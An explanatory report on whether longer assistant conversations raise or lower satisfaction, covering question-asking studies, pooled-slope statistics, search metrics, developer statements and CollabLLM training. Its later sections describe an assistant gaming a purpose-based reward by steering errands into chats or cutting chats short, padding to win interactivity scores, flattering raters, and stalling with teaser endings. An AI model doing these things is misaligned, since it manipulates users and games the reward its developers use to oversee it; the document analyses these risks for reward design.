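Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, kept the number of questions constant and varied whether the document used the answers. Users requested a short document, such as a letter, answered three questions about it, and then compared a version that used their answers with one that didn't. In 71 comparisons, they preferred the version that used their answers 41 times and the other version 25 times. The information therefore seems to help even when the dialogue stays the same length, though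 the instructions for the preferred version also called for original insights, which may have improved it.

In 36 of these cases, users then revised one or both documents. Afterwards they preferred the version based on their answers 18 times and the other 13 times, which is no longer a significant difference. But the proportions are similar to the earlier ones and the sample is half the size, so this doesn't show that corrections afterwards can replace questions beforehand.

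More exchanges also take longer, and waiting can itself affect ratings. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* reports an experiment in which people found answers that took two seconds less thoughtful and less useful than slower ones. However, *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyzed about 324,000 conversations on a website for comparing chatbots and found that slower first answers made people slightly less likely to ask a second question. A delay might therefore raise an answer's rating and shorten the conversation.

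### Later experiments on asking first

In most later studies, people liked a chatbot that asked questions before answering, at least when the answer depended on their situation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google with people's own health questions. Eight of ten people with unexplained symptoms preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered first.

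In a larger study, 130 people used both an ordinary Gemini model and a version trained to ask about their circumstances. The trained version showed its best answer so far beside its questions, so nobody had to wait for an answer. The participants who shared their conversations provided over 110 for each version. The table gives the average number of turns per conversation, with each exchange apparently counted as one turn.

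| Health question | Ordinary model | Version that asks |
|---|---|---|
| What is causing my symptoms? | 3.29 | 4.96 |
| Anything else | 4.44 | 3.43 |

The increase for symptoms is clear (p < .001), but the decrease for other questions could be chance (p = .105). On five of six measures, including helpfulness and efficiency, people were more satisfied with the version that asked questions, but they had no clear preference about which version to use in future. The satisfaction scores combine both kinds of question, so they can't confirm that the effect changes sign between them. The versions also differed in screen layout.

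Questions lengthen a conversation only if users notice them. In another of the Google studies, the chatbot placed its questions inconsistently within long answers, and only one person in ten directly answered any. One participant thought they were rhetorical.

Users' prior knowledge may matter as much as their questions. In *Should We Tailor the Talk?* (Kostric, Balog and Gadiraju, 2025), 30 computer science students looked for research papers with an assistant that had two styles. One was fast and asked many questions, while the other was slower, explained more and rarely asked anything. Students searching in their own field preferred the fast style. Those searching in physics preferred the slower style, which also helped them choose better papers. The styles differed in speed and tone as well as in the number of questions, so the questions may not explain the preferences.

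An older study, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), shows the effect of additional questions that come from confusion. Participants had to find an assigned Amazon product by answering simple questions, mostly with yes or no, until they chose to stop. Between 12 and 17% of their answers were wrong. For one group, the system used the correct answers regardless of what people said, and for another it used the answers they gave.

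| | Correct answers used | Users' own answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Rated the system 4 or 5 out of 5 | 84% | 54% |

Longer dialogues went with lower satisfaction here, as they did in many of the phone systems. But the group with the correct answers also went through more than 11 questions on average and was mostly happy, although Huang and colleagues' pilot participants had found ten too many. Answering yes or no took about seven seconds, and the system showed new products after every answer. A limit on the number of questions would therefore have to depend on how much effort each one takes and whether users can see progress.

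*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this choice as a trade-off between the burden on the user and how well the result reflects the user's preferences. Preferences are often correlated, so one answer can make the next question unnecessary. Training methods that reward useful questions are based on the same trade-off.

### Small talk before and after a good suggestion

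The effect of extra talk may even change within a single conversation. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) took 40 dialogues in which one person recommended movies to another. Five crowdworkers rated each dialogue as if the recommender were a system, and explained their ratings. Siro and colleagues conclude that small talk can make someone more satisfied if they already like a suggestion, but can have the opposite effect if they haven't liked the suggestions.

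This is plausible, because people may enjoy a story about how a film was made once they have decided to watch it, but find it annoying while they are still waiting for a film they haven't seen.

The ratings offer only indirect support. The relevance of three selected replies explained 57% of the variance in overall ratings. Crowdworkers also rated how interesting the replies were, partly by whether they contained small talk, and adding this measure raised the figure only to 58%. Small talk may have had good and bad effects that canceled out, or it may hardly have mattered. The crowdworkers were guessing at other people's satisfaction from transcripts, and nobody had varied the amount of small talk. A direct test would insert the same remark either before or after users accept a suggestion and ask those users how satisfied they were.

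In the same dialogues, a conversation could still be satisfactory after a slow start. The crowdworkers judged just over half of the dialogues inefficient, meaning that no suitable suggestion came within the first three exchanges. About 64% of these still counted as satisfactory, and some crowdworkers explained that a good suggestion eventually came.

### More satisfied and less careful

The largest recent experiment on chatbots that ask questions before answering also checked whether satisfied users had received good answers. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half got an answer immediately and half answered two questions first. The researchers had used a language model to write answers of about 200 words in advance. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement.

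| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Seconds spent reading the answer | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers followed by a request for changes or information | 54% | 40% |

All these differences are statistically significant, though the difference in satisfaction only just (p = .043). The satisfaction result agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for seven questions and comes from a much larger group. It has the same weakness, because people who were asked questions got answers based on the preferences they had just stated, while the other group got an option chosen at random. People may have liked the better fit more than the questions.

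Participants rated their satisfaction before learning about the mistakes. For example, someone who had said they wanted to fit a lock themselves might get a plan that used a bracket with a two-week delivery time, when the lock had to be in place within a week. Participants who had answered the chatbot's questions accepted 60% of its faulty answers when the mistake concerned a topic it had asked about, and 43% when it didn't.

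Asking questions added two exchanges at the start and avoided a follow-up request in about one case in seven. Part of this reduction was a benefit, because people less often had to ask for something that suited their taste better. But some of the missing requests would have been repair turns that the user needed. Participants pointed out the mistake in 30% of faulty answers when the chatbot had asked questions first and 38% when it had not, a difference that could be chance. A team that looked only at satisfaction and the number of follow-ups would see an improvement on both and miss the rise in faulty answers that people accepted. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should check their answers most carefully on the topics they have asked about.

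## General assistants: tasks and company in one product

Users of general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude choose what to ask, whereas researchers who test follow-up questions often choose for their participants. The same person may ask for a cover letter in the morning and talk about a breakup at night, or do both in one session. A designer who wants to reward short or long conversations therefore needs to know how much of the traffic is for tasks and how much is for company.

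In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify about a million messages sent from personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. About 10% were requests for tutoring or teaching, 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games and role play. Sorted another way, 49% were requests for information or advice, 40% were requests for a piece of work such as an edited email, and 11% only expressed views or feelings.

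This mix changes quickly. The share of messages about paid work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, although the number of work messages more than tripled. The decline continued through December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). By August 2026 ChatGPT had over a billion users, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists images and other media as the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. All these figures exclude company accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which also excludes the coding tool Codex, says its data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

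Anthropic counts conversations instead of messages. Its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) puts personal use of the Claude app at 42% of conversations in February 2026, up from 35% three months earlier. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of student holidays. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that personal use also varies within the week, from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends.

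Most personal use isn't for company. At weekends people ask Claude for emotional support, but also for help with medical questions and investments. Emotional support and personal advice made up 2.9% of the 4.5 million Claude conversations in a study summarized by AllMind, a news site. Some distressed users who came for help stayed for companionship, so the purpose of a session can change partway through.

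### One slope for two kinds of session

Suppose each extra turn lowers satisfaction by .10 points in a task session and raises it by .05 in a social one. These numbers are invented, and Huang and colleagues' experiment gave only weak evidence that the effect changes sign with the question. Suppose also that both kinds of session have the same average length and the same spread. If p is the share of sessions that are social, a designer who pools all sessions will find

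Pooled slope = .05 · p − .10 · (1 − p) = .15 · p − .10

If exactly two thirds of sessions are social, a team would see no overall relationship between session length and satisfaction. The team might conclude that users don't care about length, even though it matters in every session. Long sessions look bad when the social share is lower than two thirds and good when it is higher.

The table applies the formula to the ChatGPT figures, treating shares of messages as if they were shares of sessions.

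| What counts as social | Share | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships, reflection, games and role play | 2.3% | −.10 |
| Expressing views or feelings | 11% | −.08 |
| Everything outside work, June 2024 | 53% | −.02 |
| Everything outside work, June 2025 | 73% | +.01 |

Counting everything outside work as social overstates the social share, since it includes recipes and homework. With the narrower definitions, the slope stays well below zero, so extra turns would count against a general assistant with this traffic much as they do for a railway information line. But tutoring and creative writing don't fit well as either task or social use. Someone writing a story with an assistant wants a finished story and may also enjoy the writing, so a designer has to decide how to classify that session before applying the formula.

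Suppose the team bases a training reward on the slope, and that the slopes measure the causal effect of adding or removing turns. If the slope is positive, the team rewards longer sessions and every session grows by four turns. If it is negative, the team penalizes turns and every session shrinks by four.

| Share of social sessions | Pooled slope | Change in length | Task satisfaction | Social satisfaction | Average |
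|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −.07 | −4 turns | +.40 | −.20 | +.28 |
| 80% | +.02 | +4 turns | −.40 | +.20 | +.08 |

Average satisfaction rises in both cases, so the team would consider the change a success. But one group is worse off each time, and with 80% social traffic, the people with errands lose twice as much as the others gain.

Even average satisfaction may not rise, because training may lengthen some sessions more than others. A three-turn errand may be easier to stretch than a chat that is already long. If the reward adds six turns to errands and one to chats, average satisfaction falls by .08, even though the pooled slope was positive.

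Rewarding length can also change the traffic that seemed to justify it. If half the people with errands get annoyed and leave, the social share rises from 80% to 89% and the pooled slope from +.02 to +.03. The evidence for rewarding length then looks stronger, but only because those users are no longer in the data.

Real social and task sessions also differ in average length and satisfaction. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of the study by Chatterji and colleagues, reports about seven good ratings for every bad one in conversations about self-expression, but only about two for technical help. Suppose half of all sessions are social, and that social sessions average 12 turns and task sessions average eight, with a standard deviation of four turns in each group. If users also rate social sessions one point higher on average, the pooled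 slope is +.03 instead of the −.025 that the formula gives.

The pooled slope would still be +.03, making longer sessions look better, even if every extra turn lowered satisfaction by .025 in both kinds of session. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and a team can spot it only by separating the sessions by purpose.

### Web search: fewer queries, more visits

Web search companies had a similar problem years earlier. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant than the results. Microsoft's executives judged Bing partly by its share of all queries and its revenue per search,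 so the bug was an improvement by those measures.

Kohavi and colleagues' solution was to split the number of queries into three parts:

Queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Of the other two parts, Kohavi and colleagues recommend that sessions per user should go up, since satisfied people come back, and that queries per session should go down, provided that people complete their task. That condition guards against premature closing, because fewer queries can also mean that people gave up.

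If queries per session rise 10%, the total number of queries is no higher once users make about 9% fewer visits. A short experiment can easily end before visits fall that far. Changes in users' habits also outlast the experiment that caused them. Three months after another bug gave some Bing users a really bad experience, their behavior hadn't fully recovered.

Running an experiment longer makes most measures more precise, but it hardly helps with sessions per user, because differences between users grow over the weeks. To get a more precise result, experimenters need more users per day, which Bing had but a small developer may not have. In a later book, Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience that include sessions per user.

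The precedent from web search applies well to tasks, since people who search the web usually want to find something and leave. It is less helpful when people use an assistant for company, because frequent visits can also reflect dependence.

### What developers say they optimize

OpenAI has publicly adopted something close to Bing's approach. It says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. Less time in ChatGPT, it says, is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also watches whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

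On the same day, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example it published has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A satisfaction measure that counted clicks on the second button would include people who only wanted to stop.

OpenAI repeated its position when it announced plans to test ads. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists among the company's principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI planned to put ads below answers for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, so each additional answer gives the company another chance to earn money. This incentive is a reason to want evidence that OpenAI is keeping its promise, but it doesn't show that the company has broken it.

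OpenAI still treats more messages as a good sign. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start, and describes this as deeper use. The rise could come from more visits, which would fit the company's stated aims, or from longer sessions, which might not. The same people had also tried twice as many kinds of task, but that count is cumulative, so it cannot fall.

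*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. It distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to for "real positive value" and not out of compulsion. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support as well.

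Under this standard, a longer conversation is not inherently better or worse. A two-hour conversation with someone having a bad night could meet it, and so could a two-line answer about train times. The standard can't be used directly as a measure, because someone has to judge each conversation against it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be short.

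OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, while Anthropic warns that they don't necessarily mean the assistant is helpful. Bing's experience supports OpenAI's view when people come with tasks, and research on companion apps supports Anthropic's caution when they come for company. Avoiding ads doesn't fully remove the incentive to keep people coming back. A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra from a longer session, but it depends on people wanting to return next month.

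These are all statements of intent. To check them, an outsider would need figures on how session length changed when a company altered its training, and none of the statements includes such figures.

### Offers at the end of an answer

Many users first noticed the issue in the last line of ChatGPT's replies. In March 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model, and *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promised better conversational flow and fewer dead ends. Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups* reports that the company adjusted the model again later that month to cut back on teasers such as "I can tell you three things that…". People on Reddit and other forums had complained that these endings were annoying and meant to keep them engaged, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

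Forum complaints can't show how many users minded, or why the model wrote this way. Such endings could come from a reward for longer sessions, from training on single replies if raters liked offers of further help, or from an excessive effort to avoid dead ends.

An offer and a teaser also affect a conversation differently. If someone asks how to store basil, an assistant might answer fully and offer to explain freezing as well. The user can ignore the offer and still have a full answer. If the assistant instead mentions one mistake that nearly everyone makes and asks whether the user wants to hear it, it is stalling by holding back part of the answer.

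The best evidence that teasers lengthen conversations still comes from the "one more thing" reply in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. But people there were saying goodbye to a character, whereas someone with a question about basil may just close the window. A developer could test whether closing offers lengthen these conversations too by removing them for a random half of its users. Shorter sessions alone wouldn't show that the offers had been padding. The developer would also need to know whether people without them still got what they needed or came back an hour later to ask for it.

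### CollabLLM: judging a reply by what follows

Assistants can also ask too little. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that developers usually train language models on the quality of the next reply, so a model learns to answer at once even when it has to guess what the user wants. CollabLLM instead scores a reply by the conversation that is likely to follow it:

1. The model writes a possible reply to the conversation so far.
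2. A second language model plays the user, with a goal that the first model can't see, and the two continue for a few exchanges.
3. Software scores the whole conversation, including the simulated part.
4. The average score over several such continuations becomes the reward for the original reply, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

The score in step 3 is

Score = final result + interactivity − min(λ · tokens, 1)

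The final result measures how well the finished document, program or answer matches the user's goal. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Tokens are the word fragments the user has to read and write, λ is the penalty for each token, and the total penalty can't exceed 1.

A penalty on tokens is larger for a long, mistaken draft than for a short question, whereas the turn penalty of the older task systems would have been the same for both. But the token penalty has a limit of 1. If λ were set so that a conversation reached that limit at 2,000 tokens, one of 6,000 tokens would receive the same penalty. A perfect interactivity rating would cancel even the maximum penalty, so a model could benefit from padding if the judge mistook it for engagement. In Wu and colleagues' results, though, the trained models wrote less per conversation overall.

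In one example from the CollabLLM paper, a simulated user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model responds with a program that converts the text to lower case and removes common words, without checking whether the user wants either. The user corrects it, but the final program is still wrong. CollabLLM starts with a question about what the user wants and ends with a program that passes every test. A reward based only on the immediate result would score both opening replies at zero, because one contains a wrong program and the other contains none. The question is rewarded only if the score also counts later turns.

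Wu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The table compares the ordinary model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and the most interactive trained version, all talking to simulated users.

| | Ordinary | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
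| Math problems: correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per conversation, documents | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per conversation, programs | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Tokens per conversation, math | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

CollabLLM did better on every task with less text. It improved on the instructed model by two to four points. The paper's headline figure of 18.5% sounds larger because it is relative to low scores. Interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents, but this is unsurprising because interactivity was part of the reward.

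A further test used questions that people had labeled as ambiguous or clear. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the ordinary model. If a service gets nine clear questions for every ambiguous one, then for every 100 questions CollabLLM would make about four more helpful requests for clarification than the ordinary model, and about 16 more unhelpful ones. Whether the training is worth it therefore depends on the mix of traffic, as the pooled slope does.

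The study with real users was more encouraging. Wu and colleagues paid 201 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the ordinary model, and people needed 10.4% less time. CollabLLM users also needed 15.6% less time than people using the model that had only been told to ask questions. That model often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained of getting the same ones repeatedly. One CollabLLM user also had to repeat information they had already given.

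Every participant had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study doesn't show how long people would have talked if they could have stopped earlier. The time saved suggests that the exchanges were easier rather than fewer.

CollabLLM also depends on a goal that software can check. When a person wants company, there is no final result to score, so the score is only a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for its length. Simulating two or three exchanges ahead, as Wu and colleagues did, also can't show whether the person will feel better the next day.

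### Setting the sign by purpose

An obvious remedy for the problem in the pooling example is to detect what a session is for, then penalize turns in errands and reward them in chats. With two thirds of sessions social, shortening each errand by four turns and lengthening each chat by four would raise average satisfaction by .27 without lowering it for either group.

That works only if the assistant can't influence which kind of session the software detects. Suppose errands earn the usual 20 points for success minus one point per exchange, while chats earn one point per exchange. An assistant that finishes a cover letter in three exchanges gets 17 points. If it asks how the job search is going and turns the session into a chat, it earns more once the conversation reaches 18 exchanges. The software would be correct to classify that session as a chat.

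The same reward can also make an assistant too brisk. A user might mention a bad day and be happy to talk for ten exchanges, which would earn ten points. If the assistant instead treats the remark as a request, offers tips for reducing stress and ends the conversation after two exchanges, it earns 18 points, provided the software counts the tips as a success.

One safeguard is to classify the conversation's purpose from the user's first message, before the assistant has replied, and to change the classification only when the user changes the subject unprompted. But people sometimes start with a task because it is easier than saying they are lonely, and it may be hard to tell whether the assistant prompted a change of subject. An assistant that people use every day can also influence how they begin the next session.

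Another option is to leave length out of the score for chats, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The assistant would then lose its 17 points if it turned a successful errand into a chat. But if it expects an errand to score −2, because the errand needs many more turns and will probably fail, it can still raise the score to zero by changing the subject.

Even a perfect detector wouldn't settle which sign to use for tutoring, where students may need exchanges that they don't enjoy.

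### Completion, ratings and return visits

Measuring task completion directly avoids having to decide whether more turns are good or bad, because the result counts the same however many turns it took. This doesn't work for a chat, which has no task to complete. Software can test a program, but a person has to judge a cover letter or medical advice, and the programmers who worked with Copilot showed how easily users accept a wrong answer.

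Completion is also a better measure than turn count because the number of turns varies so much between products. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, an agent that works largely on its own, the median session that produces one contains a single user message. Within chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, conversations about the work of the highest-paid third of occupations have 1.53 times as many turns as those about the lowest-paid third. A flat penalty on turns would therefore be largest for the work that is probably most valuable.

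Asking users is the most direct way to learn whether they were satisfied, but an assistant can learn to please people at the moment they are asked. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. It then changed how it uses feedback and said it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer at the time.

Average ratings also depend on the mix of sessions. Self-expression sessions get seven good ratings for every bad one (87.5% good), while technical help sessions get two (67%). If ten sessions in every hundred moved from technical help to self-expression, the share of good ratings would rise by about two percentage points without any session getting better. A team that rewards average ratings would need to compare sessions with the same purpose, which again requires a detector that the assistant can't influence. The team could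 also ask a random sample of users the next day whether their problem was solved and whether they would have liked to stop sooner.

Return visits are harder to inflate within a single session, and Bing's experience supports using them as a measure for errands. But a user may also come back because yesterday's program still doesn't work. And if people who want friendship return as often as they did to Zo, an assistant rewarded for visits could learn to offer company to everyone. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user instead of sessions per user. Counting tasks would leave out repeated attempts at the same one, and language models may now recognize tasks well enough to make this possible. People who come to talk have no similar unit to count, so a developer would have to ask them whether they are glad they came back.
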